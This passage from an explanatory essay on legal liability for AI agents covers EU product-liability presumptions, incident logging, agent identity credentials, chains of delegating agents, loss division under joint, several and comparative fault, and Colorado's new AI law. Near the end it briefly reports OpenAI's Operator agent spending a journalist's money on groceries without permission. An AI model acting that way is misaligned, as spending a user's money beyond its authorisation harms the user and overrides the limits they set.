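The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or that it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and it can also ask the court to order her to disclose evidence.

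But a court can only order a defendant to disclose evidence at its disposal. A manufacturer that never kept a log has no log to withhold, so step 3 may not help her. One of the directive's recitals partly addresses this by extending the presumption of defect to products that lack logging required by law. The AI Act doesn't require logging for an ordinary file assistant, so she would have to rely on obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty. A court could reasonably count the missing log as one of the difficulties.

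She has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. But even the provider of a high-risk system might lawfully delete its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum. The Act also calls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a provider whose mistakes usually take a year to surface should keep its logs for longer than a year.

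### Who gains from a gap

In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to prove her case, so missing records usually help the defendant. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that destroyed evidence, but that is little use to a tenant who can't show that the evidence ever existed. A company that compensates her has the same problem when it tries to recover the money from a supplier.

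The directive's presumptions reverse this, because a manufacturer without records will struggle to rebut them. Careful companies are worse off without records under either system, because they can't show the care they took.

The log also puts the clerk at a disadvantage, because it identifies her in line 1 but not whoever left out the confirmation step. Investigators who look only at automatic logs will tend to identify the user.

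### What outsiders can find out

Most victims never get a court order and have to rely on public information. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), covers 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and tries to identify the parties in each. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the incidents, and its labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100.

They used the AI Act's definitions of deployer and provider. They defined the upstream provider as the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. The model labelled each party as named, described (such as "a US regional bank") or unknown.

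Records of even well-known accidents can omit one of the parties involved. In 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The records list Amazon as the deployer but don't include who made the machine.

The study's closest measure of how often records name a responsible organisation covers deliberate misuse, such as scams. In that category, 1,706 of 3,828 incidents (45%) had no responsible organisation named in their records. Deployers also seem harder to identify than providers. When a second Claude model labelled a sample of the incidents, its agreement with the first was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

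Allmendinger and colleagues then took the 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. They checked whether those reports warned investors about the type of risk involved:

- In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed the risk type beforehand and did not do so in its next report either.
- Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.
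- Companies had warned of the risk type in advance in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, and in 24% where they only deployed it.
- The companies themselves reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Counting upstream providers added 53 incidents and barely changed the results, though the comparison leaves out companies that did not file such reports, including OpenAI. Companies write these reports for investors, so one that leaves out a harm hasn't necessarily broken the law, but victims can't rely on companies to volunteer what happened.

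Public descriptions of AI agents have a similar gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 documents, and records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37. Only one document clearly described a way for people to challenge what a system had done, and it was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, which did not involve an agent.

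The researchers did not separately count how many documents provided for notifying affected people, but they found that documents acknowledging effects on outsiders rarely did. They chose the documents for their detail, and one person coded them. A research paper also has little reason to describe a complaints process. The figures therefore don't show how many working agents lack one.

Still, the tenant had this problem, since she learned of the cancellation when her key stopped working. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving people affected by an action an identifier they can quote, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to seek a correction. An email with a reference number, telling her that the agency had closed her tenancy and asking her to reply if this was wrong, would have provided most of this. She might also have kept the flat if she had read the email on holiday.

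### Tying an agent to someone responsible

The letting assistant used a clerk-level login, so the records company might not know that software had sent the request. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose giving each agent an identity with four parts:

- a fingerprint of the model, meaning a short code that changes if anyone alters the model
- a record of how the agent normally behaves, to detect a secretly swapped model
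- a cryptographic key with which the agent signs its requests
- a delegation credential, which ties the agent to a responsible person and limits what it may do and for how long

The agency could issue a credential that let the assistant edit tenancies until 31 August but not close them. The records software would check its signature and reject the cancellation. The credential would also prove afterwards what the agency had permitted, which makes it more useful than a clerk's password.

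However, if the agency had allowed closures, the wrongful closure would still have passed every check. The proposal also ties each agent to a human. In a business, the obvious person to name is the clerk who started the task, although she chose neither the software nor its permissions. It would be fairer to name the agency as the responsible party and record the clerk separately as the user.

Behavioural checks could also be difficult to run. A developer's routine update can change how a model behaves, so the software would have to tell such an update from a malicious swap.

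### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the letting agency's assistant asks a listings company's agent to find a new tenant, and that agent picks a third company's agent to write the advert. Nobody at the letting agency chose the third company, and perhaps nobody there knows it was involved. Srinivasan argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that liability rules still assume that a person authorised a particular system and that the victim can identify the developer.

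The information can also change as it passes from one agent to the next. The assistant might report that the tenant of flat 17 is "possibly leaving", and the listings agent might then tell the next agent that the flat is empty from 1 August. To find out who dropped the word "possibly", an investigator needs both messages, because the final advert wouldn't show where the change happened.

Srinivasan would require a record at every handoff of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Agents would also need identities that anyone could verify, because even a perfect log is little use if it attributes the mistake to an agent nobody can trace. The OpenTelemetry project has already published common conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and the US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan thinks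 a law is still needed to make companies use such tools.

A legal duty to record handoffs seems justified where they can lead to payments, cancellations or other serious effects on outsiders, because companies have little incentive to make themselves easier to sue. The three companies would also have to use the same reference number for the task, or an investigator would have to match their separate logs by time and guesswork. If each agent signed for the message it received, the companies could not later disagree about its wording. How to divide the loss among the agents' makers is a separate question.

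### What records cost

Logs can expose private information about tenants and staff. The log of one cancelled tenancy includes a tenant's holiday plans, and other emails will mention illness, debt or divorce. The log also shows how quickly each clerk works. Shi and DiFranzo warn against keeping everything, and suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record. The tenant would see the action that concerned her, but not the clerk's other work or the neighbours' emails. When a dispute begins, the company should keep the relevant entries beyond the normal deletion date.

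A developer may want to keep its training methods secret from competitors, and an integrator may want to do the same with its system prompt. The Product Liability Directive lets courts protect trade secrets during and after a case, so confidentiality doesn't have to block disclosure. An integrator could also log only the fingerprint of each system prompt and keep the text private. If a court later ordered the integrator to produce the text, checking it against the fingerprint would show whether it was the version that had been running.

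An agency that stores its assistant's logs but never reads them has little more than nominal oversight, and it has also created evidence of what it could have known. If the assistant handles 300 emails a day and makes 40 log entries for each, it produces about 2.2 million entries in six months. But with 180 tenancies ending each year, only about 90 closures would fall in that period, and a clerk can read the entries for those in an afternoon. Even an automatic alarm needs somebody willing to act on it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and let the test continue.

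## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

Good records may show that several companies were careless in the same accident. The tenant then needs to know how much she can claim from each, and the companies have to settle what each one pays in the end. The answers matter most when one company has run out of money.

### When one party can't pay

Under **several liability**, each party owes the victim only its own share of the loss. Under **joint and several liability**, often shortened to joint liability, each party owes the victim the whole loss, although she can't collect it more than once. A party that has paid more than its share can claim a **contribution** from the others. **Comparative fault** means reducing or dividing a claim according to how much each person, including the victim, was to blame. Someone who was 10% to blame for her own loss of €100,000 can claim at most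 €90,000.

Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of €100,000 and the victim did nothing wrong. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the integrator, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the tool provider. The integrator is insolvent and pays nothing.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator (50%) pays | €0 | €0 |
| Deployer (30%) pays | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Tool provider (20%) pays | €20,000 | €40,000 |
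| Victim recovers | €50,000 | €100,000 |

Under joint liability, the two solvent companies split the integrator's half in proportion to their own shares, 30 to 20, so the deployer ends up with €60,000 of the €100,000 loss and the tool provider with €40,000. The victim can collect the full amount from the tool provider without waiting for them to work this out, and the tool provider must then recover €60,000 from the deployer. If the deployer goes bankrupt too, the tool provider bears the whole loss even though it was only 20% responsible.

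Many American states have restricted joint liability because of results like that. Joint liability also encourages victims to sue whichever company has the most money. But under several liability, the victim bears the integrator's half, despite being the only one who did nothing wrong. The deployer at least chose the integrator and could have asked whether it was insured. This argument is weaker against the tool provider, which may never have heard of the integrator. England nevertheless applies joint liability to everyone liable for the same damage.

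### The rule in the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also uses joint liability. In the earlier example, an AI assistant deleted the family photographs of a woman in Lyon. If a defective model made the assistant defective, she can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the company that made the assistant.

An outsider's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce her claim. If a hacker used a flaw in the assistant to delete the photographs, the manufacturer would still owe her compensation for the full loss. Her own fault can reduce or defeat her claim, for example if she ignored repeated warnings that the assistant was about to delete the folder.

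The directive leaves the final division between the companies to national law, so their shares could differ between France and Germany.

For manufacturers outside the EU, the directive also lets the victim claim from other businesses, such as the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. If she can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. These rules work well for physical products such as toasters, but they may not help much if an American company lets people in Lyon download its software directly, because there may be no importer or distributor.

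### One-third for Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury put two-thirds of the fault for a fatal Tesla crash on the driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly hurt.

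The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had left safeguards out of Autopilot: it worked on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that the driver was paying attention, and didn't brake for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible, even though he was not a defendant. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

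Tesla (2025), in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, put the jury's total for compensation at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. That leaves $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla's part was:

- for her death: 33% × $59 million ≈ $19.5 million
- for Angulo's injuries: 33% × $70 million = $23.1 million
- punitive damages, which punish a defendant and don't compensate anyone for a loss: $200 million

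The jury didn't divide the punitive damages between Tesla and McGee, because they were a punishment for Tesla's own conduct. So Tesla owed about $243 million in total, nearly twice the victims' entire loss, although it had only a third of the fault.

Florida has largely abolished joint liability. McGee's share came to about $86 million, and the victims could get only what he had agreed to pay in the settlement. In a state with full joint liability, Tesla could have owed McGee's share too, less a deduction for the settlement.

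The result would also have been different if McGee himself had sued. Marquette points out that in most states, a driver with 67% of the fault recovers nothing from the carmaker. A few states would let him recover 33% of his damages.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the car's safety features. But he didn't choose to hit anyone, and attention monitoring is meant to deal with distracted drivers. His carelessness therefore increases his own share without removing Tesla's. Tesla also concedes in its motion that "any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers", which is a reason to monitor drivers more closely.

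Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July, business groups backed the appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. If they are right about the technology, this is a serious argument about the braking, but it is less convincing about where drivers could turn Autopilot on, which Tesla decided.

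The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict. If it doesn't, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million and would reduce Tesla's total to roughly $170 million. The appeal was still pending that summer.

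### Nine per cent for the railroads

The Tesla jury didn't have to explain how it reached 33%, but the trial judge in a pollution case, *Burlington Northern v. United States*, explained how he divided the liability. The case is also useful because it was decided under CERCLA, a statute that makes a company strictly liable for clean-up costs if it "arranged for" the disposal of a hazardous substance.

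Brown & Bryant, a chemical distributor in Arvin, California, spilled pesticides and weedkillers for 28 years. Two railroads owned part of its site. By 1989 the company was insolvent, and by 1998 the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million dealing with the contamination. The governments sued the railroads, as landowners, and Shell, which had supplied two of the pesticides.

In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Shell had not arranged for disposal. The Court reasoned that to "arrange" something, in ordinary English, is to act for a specific purpose, so Shell would have arranged for disposal only if it had intended some of its pesticide to be spilled. Shell knew that spills were common, but that knowledge alone was not enough. It had sold a useful product, sent its distributors safety manuals and offered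 them discounts for improving their equipment.

Justice Ginsburg dissented. Shell used to deliver in drums, which didn't leak during delivery, but it switched to tanker trucks to save money. It required its distributors to have storage tanks and specified the equipment for the transfer. Spills happened at every delivery. She thought Shell had far too much control over the process to be a seller that merely knew about a problem.

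In tracing responsibility, "arrangement" has a wider meaning than the Court gave it. The change from drums to tankers would count as an arrangement, because it affected what could go wrong and Shell knew the risk. Shell would have to explain that decision, and the manuals and discounts would be part of its defence. The Court's reading is sensible for a statute that can impose enormous bills on companies that weren't careless. An AI law with the same wording would probably not cover most model developers, since they seldom intend the harm their customers cause.

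The railroads were clearly liable as owners, but for how much? The trial judge multiplied three fractions:

- **Land:** the railroads owned 19% of the site.
- **Time:** Brown & Bryant leased their land for 13 years, about 45% of the time it operated there.
- **Type of waste:** only two of the three chemicals had caused contamination on the railroads' land that needed cleaning up, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination overall.

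**0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.056**

He rounded this up to 6%, then increased it by half to allow for errors in his estimates, which made 9%. The Supreme Court accepted the result, although it found the two-thirds figure poorly supported. It noted that land and time alone would also have given 9% (0.19 × 0.45 ≈ 0.086).

The railroads' 9% share of the $8 million in costs came to $720,000. With Brown & Bryant insolvent and Shell not liable, the governments had to bear the other $7.28 million. An appeals court had held the railroads and Shell jointly liable for the full amount, so limiting the railroads to a 9% share saved them millions.

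The judge could do this because the harm was divisible, meaning that the evidence gave him a reasonable basis for deciding how much of it each party had caused. A defendant that wants to pay only for its own part has to prove that such a basis exists. If it can't, it is liable for the whole. It can still seek contribution from others afterwards, and a court may then also consider what is fair.

Some AI losses are divisible. Suppose an assistant wrongly closes 100 tenancies, and the logs show that it misread emails in 70 cases and that an agency had typed in the wrong end date in the other 30. A court could divide the loss by counting the cases. If the logs were missing, the defendant would be worse off, because it carries the burden of proof. The tenant's hotel bill, however, is a single loss that several omissions produced together, so a court could not attribute particular nights to the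 fine-tuner.

### Three ways to set the shares

A court needs some other basis for dividing a single loss like that. Suppose all five companies in the letting case were liable to the tenant for £3,000. They could divide that sum in three ways.

**Causal contribution** divides the loss according to how much each party's conduct did to bring about the harm. This works for chemicals because each party's contribution can be measured in gallons. In the letting case, better conduct by any one company would probably have prevented the cancellation, so there is no obvious reason to say that one contributed more than another, and the natural result is equal shares.

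Dividing the loss by **fault** depends on how far each party fell short of what it should have done. The integrator is most at fault because it never tested a cancellation. It is followed by the agency (which let the assistant close tenancies without review), the records company and the fine-tuner. The developer may have done nothing wrong.

Under **cheapest prevention**, the loss falls on the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in 1970. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution next time, and nobody wastes money on more expensive ones. Suppose an automatic email asking the tenant to confirm that she is leaving would be a good precaution and would cost £3,000 to build. The records company is the cheapest preventer because it has 200 agencies as customers, so the email would cost it £15 per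 agency. The integrator has 30, so it would pay £100 per agency, and checks by clerks cost each agency £120 every year.

| Ground | Developer | Fine-tuner | Integrator | Records company | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | £600 | £600 | £600 | £600 | £600 |
| Fault | £0 | £300 | £1,350 | £450 | £900 |
| Cheapest prevention | £0 | £0 | £0 | £3,000 | £0 |

The fault figures are one reasonable judgment. Another judge could easily move several hundred pounds between the integrator and the agency, but no plausible adjustment would make all three rows match.

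In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch argues that the developer of an AI system can generally prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost of safety across its customers through the price. He makes an exception for users who understand the risk, such as a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate. In his view, users should bear more responsibility as they become better able to make an informed choice.

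This is a good starting point when the fault lies inside the system and nobody else can see it. It doesn't fit the letting case as well if "developer" means the company that trained the model. Retraining would cost far more than an automatic email, and it would make the model ask more questions in thousands of products where the questions aren't useful.

Cheapest prevention also has a practical problem. The records company might not know that it could prevent the harm most cheaply, because it doesn't know what the integrator's precautions would cost. If it guesses wrong, nobody takes the precaution. The idea is therefore more useful to a legislature deciding in advance who should have a duty than to a judge dividing a particular loss. For that division, fault seems the fairest main ground, and it already takes some account of cost, since skipping a cheap precaution is worse than skipping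 an expensive one. English courts consider both blame and causal importance when they divide a loss between defendants.

None of these divisions reduces what each company has to explain. The integrator may pay 45% of the damages, but it still owes the tenant a full explanation. Joint liability is the closest legal match, because each company owes her the whole amount until she has been paid, and the shares determine only what the companies owe one another. Likewise, Tesla's 33% share doesn't mean that it caused a third of the death.

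### Chains of agents from different makers

Dividing the loss is harder when agents choose one another. In the earlier example, the letting assistant asked a listings company's agent to find a new tenant, and that agent picked a third company's agent to write the advert. Suppose the advert wrongly offers an occupied flat, and a man who relies on it loses £2,000.

Srinivasan explains why existing rules struggle with this. The law on component parts assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, but here software chose them while it was running. An employer or principal answers for someone it authorised, yet no person authorised the third agent. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't settle how three companies should share the loss. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between three rules:

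- **Joint and several liability:** the man can claim £2,000 from any of the three makers. He is well protected, but the small company that wrote the advert may have to pay for a mistake in the instructions it received.
- **Proportional fault:** each maker pays for its own share. He needs to know who did what, and he loses the share of any maker he can't find.
- **A presumption against the maker of the coordinating agent:** that company bears primary responsibility unless it can show that it shouldn't.

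The presumption looks like the best of these for the victim's first claim. The coordinating agent received the original request, so its maker is the easiest to find. The maker can also restrict which other agents its agent may use, and it has a strong reason to keep logs, because it can use them to avoid liability. If the log shows that the letting assistant wrote "possibly leaving" and the listings agent dropped the word "possibly", the assistant's maker can rebut the presumption and the man can claim against the listings company.

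The rule is difficult to apply here because the listings agent also delegated work, which made it a coordinator too. A court could treat each maker as the coordinator of whatever its own agent handed on. Large companies might also respond to the rule by letting their agents work only with each other, which would be safer but would shut out smaller makers. "Primary responsibility" also needs a clearer meaning. It could mean that the coordinator's maker pays the victim first and recovers the money from the others, or that it bears the largest share in the end. Paying first is much easier to justify, because the coordinator's maker may have done nothing wrong.

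### Duties to speak up

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, argue that liability law focuses too much on whether a party is liable at all, when several parties may each have a small share of the responsibility. They propose partial duties, with partial liability to match. For example, a party that can notice a problem but not fix it could have a duty to report it without a duty to solve it.

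The fine-tuner is a good candidate for a share of the loss. It couldn't add a confirmation step to somebody else's product, but it could have told the integrator that nearly all its training emails used "giving notice" to mean moving out. If it said nothing, the amount it owes could depend on how likely a warning was to have helped. Herbosch describes how courts in medical cases sometimes award damages for a lost chance, multiplying the loss by the probability that the carelessness caused it. If there was a 40% chance that the integrator would have acted on the warning, the fine-tuner would owe 40% of the £3,000 loss, or £1,200.

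Partial liability is hard to combine with joint liability. If the fine-tuner owed the tenant the full £3,000 whenever the other companies were insolvent, its duty would not really be partial. A legislature that wants partial duties would probably have to make them several, and accept that victims will sometimes recover less than their full loss.

Custers and colleagues also suggest presuming that every stakeholder is liable unless it proves that it owed no duty of care. This would stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming each other. But it could force dozens of suppliers to hire lawyers over one cancelled tenancy, including some with only a slight connection to it. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could discourage innovation. A narrower version would apply the presumption only to companies that changed the system, connected it to something or put it to use.

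### Colorado chooses relative fault

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI law. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The law covers software that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. Morrison Foerster (2026) says the software's output must be more than a trivial factor, but ranking, scoring or recommending people can be enough. If such a decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination laws, both the developer and the deployer can be liable. DLA Piper (2026) reports that liability depends on their relative fault.

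Suppose an employer in Denver uses a vendor's screening software and unlawfully rejects an applicant, who loses $50,000. If the vendor has 60% of the fault, it owes $30,000 and the employer owes $20,000. This appears to be several liability, in which case the applicant would not recover the vendor's $30,000 if the vendor went bankrupt.

The meaning of "fault" isn't obvious in a disparate-impact claim like Derek Mobley's against Workday, because such a claim can succeed even if nobody was careless. A court might ask who chose the criteria, who had the figures that would have revealed the problem and who ignored a warning, which are much the same questions used to trace responsibility. According to Mondaq, the tool's intended use matters too. That should help a vendor whose customer used scheduling software to rank applicants.

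The companies can't use their contract to undo this division. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and deployers can't shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, and Mondaq adds that a clause indemnifying a party for its own violations is void. A vendor with strong bargaining power therefore can't make a small employer pay for the vendor's discrimination. This significantly limits the indemnities AI suppliers usually demand, but only for discrimination. If the same software rejected the applicant because it misread her phone number, the ordinary contract terms would still apply.

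### Paying without dividing

All these rules cost money to apply. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Hiring experts to divide that sum between the developer, the grocery site and the user would be absurd. Even the tenant's £3,000 could be used up by the cost of a dispute among five companies.

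As an alternative, Haykel discusses no-fault compensation schemes, in which a fund pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use similar schemes when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or when nobody is liable under the directive. Preferably, these schemes should not rely on public money.

A fund would have paid for the tenant's hotel while the companies were still arguing. But if every company paid the same levy, the integrator would save nothing by testing its product. The fund could charge companies with more accidents a higher levy, or reclaim large payments from whoever was at fault. Either way, somebody would still have to trace responsibility for the larger losses, but the victim would not have to wait for the answer.
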